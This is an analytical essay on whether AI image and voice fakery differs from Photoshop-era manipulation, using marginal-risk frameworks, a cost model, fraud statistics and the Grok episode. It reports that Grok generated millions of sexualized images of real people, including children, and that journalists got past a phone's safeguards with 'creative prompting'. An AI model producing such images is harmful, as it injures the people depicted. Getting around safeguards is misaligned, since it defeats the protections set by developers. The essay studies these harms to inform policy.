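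Other research suggests why the worries fade. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes the "privacy panic cycles" that followed the arrival of portable cameras and, much later, drones, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may subside in the same way. It adds that blackmail with a deepfake is neither new nor ethically puzzling, since everyone knows that deceiving people to coerce them is wrong. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much blackmail to expect. Deepfake tools could make this familiar crime easier to commit and therefore more common, which people would want to know even though the ethics are clear.

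### Why the record looks so reassuring

The outside view requires a fair sample of past warnings, and the familiar list of technology panics isn't one, because we call a warning a panic once we know that little came of it. In the 1920s some public-health scientists warned that leaded gasoline would poison people, and they were right. Their warning is now remembered as part of the history of lead poisoning, not as a technology panic. Leaving out cases like this makes alarm look less justified than it was. Finding out how often alarms prove false would require collecting them as they were raised, before the results were known.

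The fact that people stopped fearing a technology doesn't show that it was harmless. Orben finds that evidence rarely ends a panic, and that people instead start worrying about something newer. Something similar may have happened with photo editing. People came to argue less about retouched models, but there was no sign that the pictures had stopped making young women unhappy with their bodies.

Most of Orben's cases also differ from AI fakery in who might be harmed. People worried that radio, comics and television would damage the children who used them, whereas the main worry about deepfakes is that one person will use them against another. Familiarity with radio may well have reassured parents that it was safe, since they could watch their own children listening, but nobody is reassured when an extortionist becomes familiar with deepfakes. In Bartha's terms this looks like a critical disanalogy,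 and spam or counterfeiting would be a closer match than radio.

A false alarm about an early tool may also be poor evidence about its successors. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release a text generator called GPT-2 because it might be misused. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini recalls that he went to a discussion of the model on Google's behalf to argue that the caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now says he was right "for the wrong reasons". The model was too incompetent to hurt anyone, and the people worried about later models had the better argument.

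Orben herself expects that someone will sooner or later invent a truly harmful technology, and she cautions that the past often differs too much from the future to predict the effects of new technologies. She also cites the British scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects become visible, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. In a later article in *Science*, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued that technology companies use the slow pace of research to resist intervention, according to the University of Cambridge. Her history is a good reason to distrust confident alarm, but it gives much less support to Westling's advice that legislators should wait and let society adapt.

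### Measuring what a new tool adds

Instead of asking which old technology a new one resembles, we can ask about its marginal risk, or how much harm it adds. The best-known method for assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They studied AI models whose weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, anyone can download. Once its developer has released such a model, nobody can call it back or reliably monitor its use. Their framework has six steps:

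1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without such models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as email filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen the defences or build new ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

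A frightening threat can look much smaller after the second and third steps. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds little. A filter that catches fraudulent emails may catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse: targeted email fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, and sexual images of children. They found the analysis incomplete in six. They say this doesn't make those studies wrong, but the studies aren't enough by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk. Seven studies is a small sample, and several of the 25 authors worked at organizations that release or host open models, such as Meta, EleutherAI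 and Hugging Face. But their own worked case on intimate images found a considerable marginal risk, so they didn't use the framework only to dismiss concerns.

The framework shows what each side in the Photoshop debate leaves out. "You could already do this in Photoshop" addresses part of the second step and none of the other five. Weatherbed's demonstration with the Pixel phone mostly concerns the first step and leaves the fourth open, while Westling's point about adaptation concerns the fifth.

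### Which baseline?

Marginal risk is the risk added relative to a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) contrasts two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they mean, and the choice can greatly change the estimated marginal risk.

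Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model makes successful impersonation scams 5 percent more common than its predecessor did. A company that always compares its model with the previous one will report only a 5 percent increase each time, because the baseline rises with each model. After ten models, scams will be about 63 percent more common than they were originally (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that by October 2025 at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication, when describing how they assess risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to relax their own safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards,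 on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. OpenAI added conditions, including that its safeguards would stay stronger than the rival's.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the total would stay the same. For deliberate misuse, it would stay the same only if bad actors already knew about the rival model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two together. Accidental harms grow with the number of people exposed. Even if every company judged its own contribution correctly, small increases could add up unnoticed, or one careless company could lower the standard for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of such "risk creep".

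People in the Grok dispute used both baselines, comparing Grok with rival generators and with Photoshop. Grok's marginal risk looks close to zero when compared with rival generators but could be large when compared with Photoshop, because the extra effort of editing by hand may have limited the number of such pictures.

Some critics object to any marginal reasoning when the existing risk is already unacceptable. If a town's water contains twice the safe amount of lead, a factory owner can't justify polluting it further by showing that the factory would add only 1 percent more. Williams and colleagues give a legal example in which a worker spends his career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill without that mine. If that were a good defence, nobody would be responsible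 for his death. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

The framework survives these objections if it is used for limited purposes. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the present state of things, and they say their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but call marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It is often easier to estimate than total risk, and it helps show whether restricting a particular tool would protect anyone. A small marginal risk doesn't mean that the total risk is tolerable.

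People who make the Photoshop argument claim that AI fakery resembles what people did by hand, so the fair comparison is with hand editing and the defences that existed before AI. Showing that this year's generator is hardly worse than last year's doesn't support that claim.

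## What changes when a fake image takes seconds instead of hours?

To add a crashed bicycle to a street photograph by hand, an editor has to find a picture of one lying at a suitable angle, cut it out, scale it, match its color and sharpness to the scene, and paint a shadow that falls in the same direction as the others. A mistake at any step can reveal the fake. Whole Earth Review's fake image of flying saucers took six hours to make.

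In August 2024, journalists at The Verge used the Google Pixel 9, the phone in Weatherbed's example, to add a crashed bicycle to a photo of a city intersection. Its software generated new pixels to fit both the typed request and the surrounding picture, so it handled angle, light and shadow automatically. Each fake took less than ten seconds, according to a Verge passage in NextDraft's *Picturing the Near Future*. That is about 2,000 times as fast as the saucers were made.

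Information Age reports that the journalists got around the phone's safeguards with "a little creative prompting". They added car wrecks, smoking bombs in public places and sheets that seemed to cover corpses. Google replied that its tools follow users' requests and so "may create content that may offend".

Asking whether an image could be made in Photoshop is no longer a useful test, because Photoshop itself now takes typed requests. People who say "you could already do this in Photoshop" are right that a skilled editor could have made nearly all of these pictures by hand. But more people now find a fake worth making, because it takes seconds instead of hours.

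### What a lower cost does to the number of fakes

A simple model shows why cost matters even if the pictures get no better. Imagine a large group of people who each have some use for one fake picture. For some it is a joke worth a few cents, and for others a fraud worth hundreds of dollars. Suppose these gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10, so that small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare. Each person makes the fake only if the gain exceeds the cost, *c*, in dollars. The share of people who go ahead is then

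share = e^(−c/10)

Suppose editing a fake by hand takes an hour and a half of work at $30 an hour, for a cost of $45. The share of potential fakes that people make is then e^(−4.5), or about 1.1 percent. If a typed request costs 5 cents, the share is e^(−0.005), or about 99.5 percent. The number of fakes rises roughly 90-fold without anyone becoming more malicious.

These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the mean gain were $50, the same fall in cost would produce only about 2.5 times as many fakes, and if it were $5, about 8,000 times as many. The increase depends on how large the old cost was compared with a typical gain. Cheap editing therefore makes the most difference to fakes that people make on a whim, and little difference to a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars, since he would have paid for the work anyway.

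The typical faker also changes. When a fake costs $45, the people who bother gain $55 on average, but at 5 cents the average gain is about $10. Most of the newcomers don't want the fake very much, so a modest obstacle would stop many of them. If a fee, a refusal or a realistic chance of punishment raised the cost to $10, the share of people who bother would fall from 99.5 percent to 37 percent.

The model limits each person to one fake, but someone who can make one with almost no effort may make fifty. It also assumes that everyone has already thought of making a fake, and it doesn't measure harm.

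Faster fakery is most worrying when each fake harms a different person. Faked nudes of a thousand schoolgirls can hurt a thousand people. A thousand false pictures of the same politician may not do a thousand times the harm of one, because they compete for the same viewers and newspapers can reject all of them.

### Fakes that nobody has to believe

Non-consensual intimate imagery is one such harm, and public awareness does little to protect against it. When people edited photographs by hand, the effort and skill required were probably the main limits on how many of these images they made.

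Those limits protected some people more than others. A fake nude of a film star could reach a huge audience, which might justify hours of a skilled editor's work. A fake of a classmate or colleague interests few people, so whoever wanted one usually had to make it himself. Being able to make a fake of a specific person easily therefore matters most for people who aren't famous.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their marginal-risk framework to fake sexualized images of real people, in an analysis they call preliminary. They describe the makers as individuals and organized groups who target public figures and people they know. People had made such images in Photoshop for years and had made more with early machine-learning tools. Users of a single bot on a messaging service had generated over 100,000 sexualized images of women. Social networks could already remove the pictures, and a nonprofit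 called StopNCII coordinated removal across sites.

Kapoor and colleagues then compared openly released AI models with Photoshop and concluded that people without expertise could use adapted models much more easily. They pointed to several incidents in which people had already used them. Many openly released models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so Kapoor and colleagues saw little hope of containing them. They saw more promise in acting against the distribution of the pictures and of models adapted to make them, but doubted that laws would work well where people share images anonymously or through encrypted services.

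This is a good argument that the marginal risk is considerable, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many more pictures people make. It also contrasts open models with closed ones, which run on a company's servers, where the company can block abusive requests. The Grok case soon showed that a company may not block such requests even when it can.

### Eleven days of Grok

X users began asking Grok to undress people in late December 2025, and interest surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

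The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexualized.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (nine days) |
| All images posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January |
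| What it counted | Sexualized images of women, men or children | Sexualized images of women |
| Share | About 65 percent | At least 41 percent |
| Estimate | 3 million | 1.8 million |

Both used AI to sort the images, and the Times journalists also checked a selection by eye. Much of the gap between the estimates may come from what each group counted. The center included anyone in underwear, swimwear or "similarly revealing clothing", according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

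With 20,000 pictures in the sample, chance error hardly affects the center's total. It matters more for the center's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children, which rests on 101 of those pictures. Allowing for chance error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

A bigger problem is that the center did not examine the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of imaginary people generated from scratch. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written summary, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which the center did not establish.

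If only a tenth of the 1.8 million images the Times reported showed a real woman without her consent, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

The episode is also a nearly ideal test of whether it helps for viewers to know that an image is AI-made. Grok posted these images from its own account, so anyone who saw them there could tell that an AI system had made them, and a "made with AI" label would have added no new information. Even so, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January about a sexualized picture of herself.

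The 14-fold rise in output supports the cost model less strongly than it appears to. The editing feature was new and Musk had just advertised it to an enormous audience, so many users may have tried it because they had just heard of it. The drop that followed is better evidence about cost. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. But some of the demand may have moved to Grok's separate app and website, which continued to make sexual content in private, where outsiders could not count it.

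### What counts of child abuse imagery can show

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before. AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and analysts placed 65 percent of them in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

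The 14 percent increase combines a rise in videos with a fall in still images. The 2024 total was roughly 7,000, nearly all of them stills. In 2025, analysts found 4,586 stills, about a third fewer, although the tools were getting better and easier to use. The number then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports the foundation's October update, which counted 6,310 stills in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025.

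Offenders may have switched to video in 2025, but the production of stills is unlikely to have swung so sharply. The counts probably also reflect how analysts search. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists "where our analysts are looking" among the influences on its video total.

Counts of discovered material give a minimum, since a trained analyst has assessed every item. They can also reveal a new kind of material. More searching alone can't explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443. But the rise isn't a clean test of whether faster production leads to more fakes, because the software had also become much better at making realistic video.

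The counts don't measure how much material exists or how many children it depicts. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that some makers produce large sets of pictures of one child. AI accounted for only 1 percent of the 449,298 criminal images the foundation recorded in 2025, and about 5 percent of the criminal videos. A defender of the Photoshop argument can fairly say that most known abuse imagery still doesn't come from AI.

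Children's own reports come closer to a count of victims. Report Remove, a British helpline, helps people under 18 remove or block sexual images of themselves. In 2025 it received 397 reports that included images the child believed someone had faked. It received 420 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). These figures depend on how many children know about the helpline, though not on where analysts look. "Faked" here also covers ordinary photo editing, so we can't be certain that AI caused the rise.

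The foundation's analysts also find new AI-made images of known abuse victims, who have to live with further pictures of themselves years after the original crime.

### "Any tool can do it"

Musk blames the users, and his company xAI, which develops Grok, has acted on that view. It has begun suing users who it alleges got around Grok's blocks to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Much of this position is sound. Someone who asks for a picture of an undressed classmate does wrong, just as they would if they made it with scissors and glue. Most uses of image software are innocent, and a company can't foresee every abuse.

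Many other tools can do the same thing. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* described a test using four app-store accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. The researchers tried the top search results on AI-generated photos of fictional women and found 135 apps that could undress the person in a photo or put her into a sexual video. Parental controls made little difference to what the boy's accounts could download.

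The project also reports that people have downloaded these apps 5.5 billion times, an average of about 41 million per app. But the searches included general phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", so many of these people probably wanted to touch up holiday pictures, not undress someone. The test is good evidence that a teenager can easily get such an app, but it doesn't measure how often people misuse one.

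The neutral-tool defence is flawed because a tool's design affects how many users request fakes, even if each user is fully responsible for what he requests. In the cost model, the number of fakes rises 90-fold without any change in users' character.

A new tool can make a difference even when similar ones already exist. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos at the height of its popularity in 2023. Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The comparison is rough, because the forum's videos were probably more explicit than most of Grok's bikini pictures. Other tools were already available in December 2025, but experts on online harassment told the Times that the scale and public nature of Grok's output were unique. Grok could do little that its rivals couldn't, but it seems to have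 led people to make many more of these images.

Punishing users one at a time also has a limited effect. If a lawsuit costs a faker $10,000 but only one faker in 10,000 is sued, lawsuits add an average of $1 to the cost of a fake. In the model above, that would deter about one faker in ten. A company that refuses requests for fakes can stop all the casual users at once, although determined ones may go elsewhere.

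### Removing the pictures

The main federal law in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires social networks and similar sites to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The sites had a year to prepare, so the removal rule did not yet apply when Grok was posting its millions of images.

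It would have applied to only some of them anyway. The act covers nudity, sexual acts and sexual fluids, so an ordinary bikini picture falls outside it. A victim also has to find the picture before asking for its removal, and by then others may have copied it. The duty does little to make such pictures harder to produce, but it is still valuable because it gives adults a quick way to get them removed, which Noelle Martin did not have in 2012.

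X's own limits applied earlier, when users requested an image. On 14 January, about a week after restricting the feature to paying users, X stopped everyone from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. After that, most requests for bikinis produced no image, but Grok still generated pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X was slower to remove existing images. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still available on X, and some pictures remained accessible through direct links after X had taken down the posts.

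App stores have also tightened their written rules. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project contacted Apple, the company explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and made its ban on hidden features stricter. Google suspended some apps and restricted related searches. But removed apps kept working on phones that already had them. Both companies had prohibited such apps before the test, so the new wording will matter only if they enforce it better than they enforced the old rules.

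### Minnesota's attempt to regulate the tools

Minnesota went further than other states with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person's body when the original photo did not. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it aims to prevent such images from being made. The law passed 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

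xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. One of the company's examples is an AI-made picture that Trump posted of himself and members of his cabinet in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The company argued that the law could cover the men's bare chests, as News From The States reports. It also said that the law would catch all sorts of satirical, scientific and harmless pictures.

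The example shows a drafting problem, since a law against humiliating private people shouldn't reach a joke about politicians at a pool. A narrower definition might fix that. It is harder to decide whether a state may stop someone from making a picture he might never show to anybody. A ban on creation can prevent the harm to an identifiable victim that a ban on publication punishes, but it also covers pictures that would have stayed on one person's phone.

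Minnesota replied that states "are not powerless to stop the tools". Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI's delay in suing made its claim of urgent harm unconvincing. xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota before the second ruling, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The change is an early sign that a law aimed at tools can alter them quickly, but it doesn't show that fewer people became victims.

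On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. xAI told the court that Grok's image generator has "rigorous protections" against sexualized pictures of real people. But five children have brought a class action alleging that people used Grok to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse material, and two Arkansas families have filed a similar suit.

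### British and European measures

Britain targets both fake sexual images and the AI tools used to make them. Realistic AI-made child sexual abuse images are illegal there on the same terms as photographs, and a 2025 act made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Pandey reports that adapting an AI model to produce child abuse material, or distributing such a model, is also illegal, and that developing one can bring up to five years in prison. The government has also moved to ban nudification tools and to let approved bodies test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children.

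The testing plan addresses the risk that safety researchers commit a crime when they try to make a model produce such images. But the Internet Watch Foundation objects that companies still have no legal duty to test their models before release. It is too early to judge the British measures by the rising counts for 2026, because analysts may be finding more, and a ban on making new tools doesn't remove the copies people already have.

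A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share manipulated sexual images without consent, if doing so is likely to cause serious harm. AI-made child sexual abuse imagery, however, is not illegal in every member state. A proposed directive that would criminalize making and sharing it across the union has been under negotiation since 2024.

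## Does the comparison hold for cloned voices and live impersonation?

Before AI, someone who wanted to fake a voice could rearrange pieces of a taped recording or find a mimic. Splicing tape limited the faker to words the person had been recorded saying, and the joins tended to spoil the rhythm. A mimic could say anything and answer questions, but good mimics were rare and mostly imitated famous people, so a criminal could hardly have hired one to imitate a private person, such as a particular accountant's daughter.

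Voice cloning removes both limits. In a typical system, one program turns typed text into a description of its sounds, stress and rhythm, and another turns that description into speech in a chosen person's voice. Farid wrote in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes* (2022) that recreating a voice usually took several hours of recordings, although a British firm had recreated the actor Val Kilmer's voice from 30 minutes. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, now warns that 15 seconds or less is enough, which a holiday video can supply. Barrington and colleagues found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) that listeners mistook a clone for the real person about 80 percent of the time.

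The fake can also hold a conversation. A scammer can speak while software changes his voice, or a language model can write replies for the cloned voice to read. For video, Farid describes "puppet-master" deepfakes, in which software tracks one person's expressions and head movements and transfers them to another person's face in real time. Some impostors don't need to improvise, because a scammer with a script, like an interviewer, can prepare most questions in advance. For *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers staged Zoom interviews in which one of the two interviewers spoke only through clips of a voice cloned from less than five minutes of samples.

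Photoshop had been on sale for 27 years when deepfake videos got their name, and by then millions of people had edited a picture or laughed at a bad edit. Before voice cloning, no cheap program could fake a chosen person's voice, so the public had no similar practice in doubting familiar voices. But people had long dealt with liars on the telephone. In the "grandparent scam", a sobbing caller says "Grandma, it's me" and waits for the victim to supply a name. The scam worked for years even though the caller didn't really sound like the grandchild.

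### A fake with one listener

Most of the checks that limited doctored pictures are missing from phone calls. Cost and lack of skill no longer stop many people from faking a voice. No editor reviews a call before it reaches the target, because phone companies connect calls without listening to them.

A cloned voice usually has only one listener and often leaves no recording to examine afterwards, whereas shoppers could compare Time's darkened O.J. Simpson mugshot with Newsweek's. A picture desk can also hold a doubtful photograph until someone has checked it, but the target of a fake emergency call has to decide within minutes while the caller insists there is no time to hang up.

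A scammer has no professional reputation to lose. Fraud has always been a crime, but the people behind it can be hard for police to reach. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams against Americans to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to carry them out.

Public awareness can still help, but there is no editor to complain to. Someone who knows about voice cloning has to remember it during a frightening call and act on that knowledge.

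Some cloned voices do reach a wide audience, as in fake celebrity adverts on social networks. The network takes money for the advert and could reject it, and people who see it can report it. The comparison with photo editing fits these adverts better because the network can act as a gatekeeper, but it has to screen the adverts and reject the fakes.

### What the fraud figures count

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that it classed as AI-related. Losses from these complaints totaled $893 million, about 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion reported to it for all crimes.

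| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

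Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money, whether by email, phone or video. The FBI's full breakdown by crime adds up to only about $799 million, so some of these shares may be slightly low.

A bigger problem is that the label "AI-related" means only that the complaint refers to AI. It leaves out victims who never realized that a voice or face was fake, and the FBI thinks there are many of them. It could also include a conventional swindle that promised profits from an "AI trading program". The FBI had not used the label in earlier years, so it can't show a trend.

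The family-emergency call in a cloned voice is probably the most familiar example of the danger, but the recorded losses are small. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, and the FBI does not make clear whether all of those complaints mentioned AI.

A longer series comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which received 37,340 consumer reports of scammers posing as family or friends in 2022, 33,759 in 2023 and 34,377 in 2024. Cheap voice cloning was spreading in those years, and if it had led to a wave of successful calls, the number of reports should have risen. But the series doesn't separate calls from text messages, so a fall in texts could hide a rise in calls.

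Small samples can give a more alarming impression. The National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) shows that among complaints from people whom scammers contacted offline, the share about family and friend impostors rose 169 percent. But the league received only about 22 complaints about such impostors in all, and their share of all complaints barely changed.

Impersonation of every kind is growing. The FTC reported in June 2026 that Americans had lost $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Many of the costliest scams began with a fake security alert, often from a bank. Few customers know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so a scammer can pose as an employee there using his own voice. Losses had already reached $2.7 billion by 2023, according to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*,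 so roughly two-thirds of the increase came between 2020 and 2023, when voice cloning was less accessible.

Canadian fraud losses look flat so far. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Prevention Month 2026* (2026) gives reported losses of C$704 million for 2025, half from investment fraud. The centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026) gives C$351 million for all fraud in the first half of 2026, almost exactly the same rate. The centre estimates that victims report only 5 to 10 percent of fraud, so true losses are much higher in both periods.

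Companies that sell protection against scams publish far larger numbers. ScamVerify's *1 in 4 Americans Hit by AI Deepfake Voice Scams in 2026* puts 2025 losses to "AI-enabled fraud" at $12.5 billion, 14 times the FBI's figure. According to the FTC, people reported losing the same amount to fraud of every kind in 2024, so ScamVerify's figure is hard to accept as a measurement of AI fraud.

In another survey, by the call-protection company Hiya, one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, reports that another 24 percent said they couldn't tell the difference. People who can't recognize a cloned voice can't reliably report whether they have heard one, so the one-in-four figure measures how many people suspect they received such a call.

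### The Arup theft and the Carney adverts

In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. It invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions. He was suspicious, but the people on the call looked and sounded like his colleagues, and he sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). The theft was nearly as large as all the business email compromise losses that Americans linked to AI in 2025.

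Police said that the scammers in this case had recorded the videos in advance and that the fakes did not converse with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). So although people often cite the case as proof that live deepfakes work, it shows only that a recorded video can overcome a sensible person's doubts, not that a deepfake can survive questioning. The employee discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office, Construction Management reports. If he had done so before the first transfer, he might have prevented the whole loss.

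The adverts with Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's likeness worked differently. In the summer of 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Ontario, saw a Facebook video in which Carney seemed to say that the Bank of Canada would back a C$350 investment in cryptocurrency. Soon afterwards someone called and told her the investment had tripled. Toronto Life's *An Ontario senior lost $900,000 in a crypto scam* reports that she eventually lost more than C$900,000. *Your Face Is Not Yours* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that she cashed in a retirement fund and mortgaged her home. Another Ontario woman, Deborah Friesen, invested C$13,000 after seeing a similar video, then C$70,000 more after months of daily calls from a man she came to regard almost as a friend.

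In both cases, the scam first reached its victims through a deepfake, and callers obtained most of the money later. An older scam could have begun with a doctored photograph of Carney and an invented quotation. A talking video is probably more persuasive, but we can't tell from either case by how much.

### How much would have happened anyway?

For the Photoshop argument, the relevant number is the loss that AI added. A rough formula is

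added loss = *L* × *s* × (1 − *w*)

where *L* is the total loss, *s* is the share of it that involved AI, and *w* is the part of that share that scammers would have stolen anyway.

For American investment fraud in 2025, *L* was $8.65 billion. If we take *s* from the FBI's complaints (7.3 percent) and guess that *w* is 80 percent, AI added about $126 million. But CP24 (2025), a Canadian news channel, reported that most of Canada's cryptocurrency investment frauds in 2024 involved AI-altered videos. If *s* were 50 percent, the same guess about *w* would give $865 million. If *w* were 100 percent, AI would have added nothing in either case. We therefore can't work out how much AI added from how often it appears in fraud unless we also know *w*.

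Neither number is well known. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes an attempt to estimate how many Americans lose money each year to investment scams that use deepfakes. Investment fraud complaints had risen about 1.5-fold in a year and losses about 1.3-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that systematic data are limited, partly because embarrassed victims stay silent. Estimating marginal risk requires knowing which model the criminals used and how existing defences performed, but incident reports rarely record either, as Mai (2026) notes in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*.

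There are some hints that *w* is high. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the underground forum Dread, found that the forum's fraud trade existed before generative AI became public. Discussion of AI was concentrated in the hacking section, while other discussion was spread fairly evenly across the sections on hacking, stolen cards and fraud. But fraudsters can use AI without discussing it on the forum.

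In the Arup case, however, the employee had doubted the written message, and the video call seems to have persuaded him. Without the video, the theft might well have failed. So the claim that AI fakery is "nothing new" is wrong for some expensive frauds, even if voice cloning has not yet produced a visible surge in scams that fake a family emergency.

### Checks that ignore the voice

A defender of the Photoshop argument can point out that people can check a caller's story even if they can't recognize a fake voice. ConsumerAffairs (2026) advises anyone who gets an emergency call from a daughter to hang up and call her directly, and anyone who hears from a bank to call the number on their card. This works equally well against a perfect clone and a bad one, and it takes almost no effort, however good the fake is.

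Families can also agree on a code word, which a scammer can't learn from public recordings of someone's voice. It helps when the family can't reach the relative, or when the caller claims the police have taken her phone. However, the family has to choose the word beforehand and remember it under stress.

Few figures exist on how many people use either habit. The FTC (2025) has distributed more than 23.5 million leaflets, bookmarks and other items since 2014 in a campaign that covers family-emergency scams, among other frauds, but that figure doesn't measure how many people hang up and call back. Researchers have concentrated on whether people can hear a fake, usually in short recordings such as the 10-to-15-second clips in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), so we know less about what people do during a real call.

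Calling back also does little to prevent the frauds with the largest measured losses. People who see a Carney advert can't ring the prime minister to check, and a victim who calls her "adviser" back will reach the scammer. She needs someone independent, such as her bank, to question the payment.

Banks can delay, check or freeze a payment without knowing whether anyone used AI. Since October 2024, Britain has allowed banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. It also requires them to refund most victims of fraudulent domestic transfers up to £85,000, which gives them a financial reason to look for fraud. British banks also check whether the name a customer enters for the recipient matches the account. In the United States, the FBI asks banks to freeze money that has already been transferred. It did so for 2,651 incidents in 2024, and the banks froze $469 million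 of the $651.5 million that victims had lost.

That 72 percent is impressive, but those cases were a small part of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. Speed and the method of payment both matter. Almost three-quarters of the AI-related losses in 2025 were in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, and a bank can't recall a cryptocurrency payment. The bank's best chance to intervene is when the customer first moves savings out of an ordinary account.

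### The precedent of faked caller numbers

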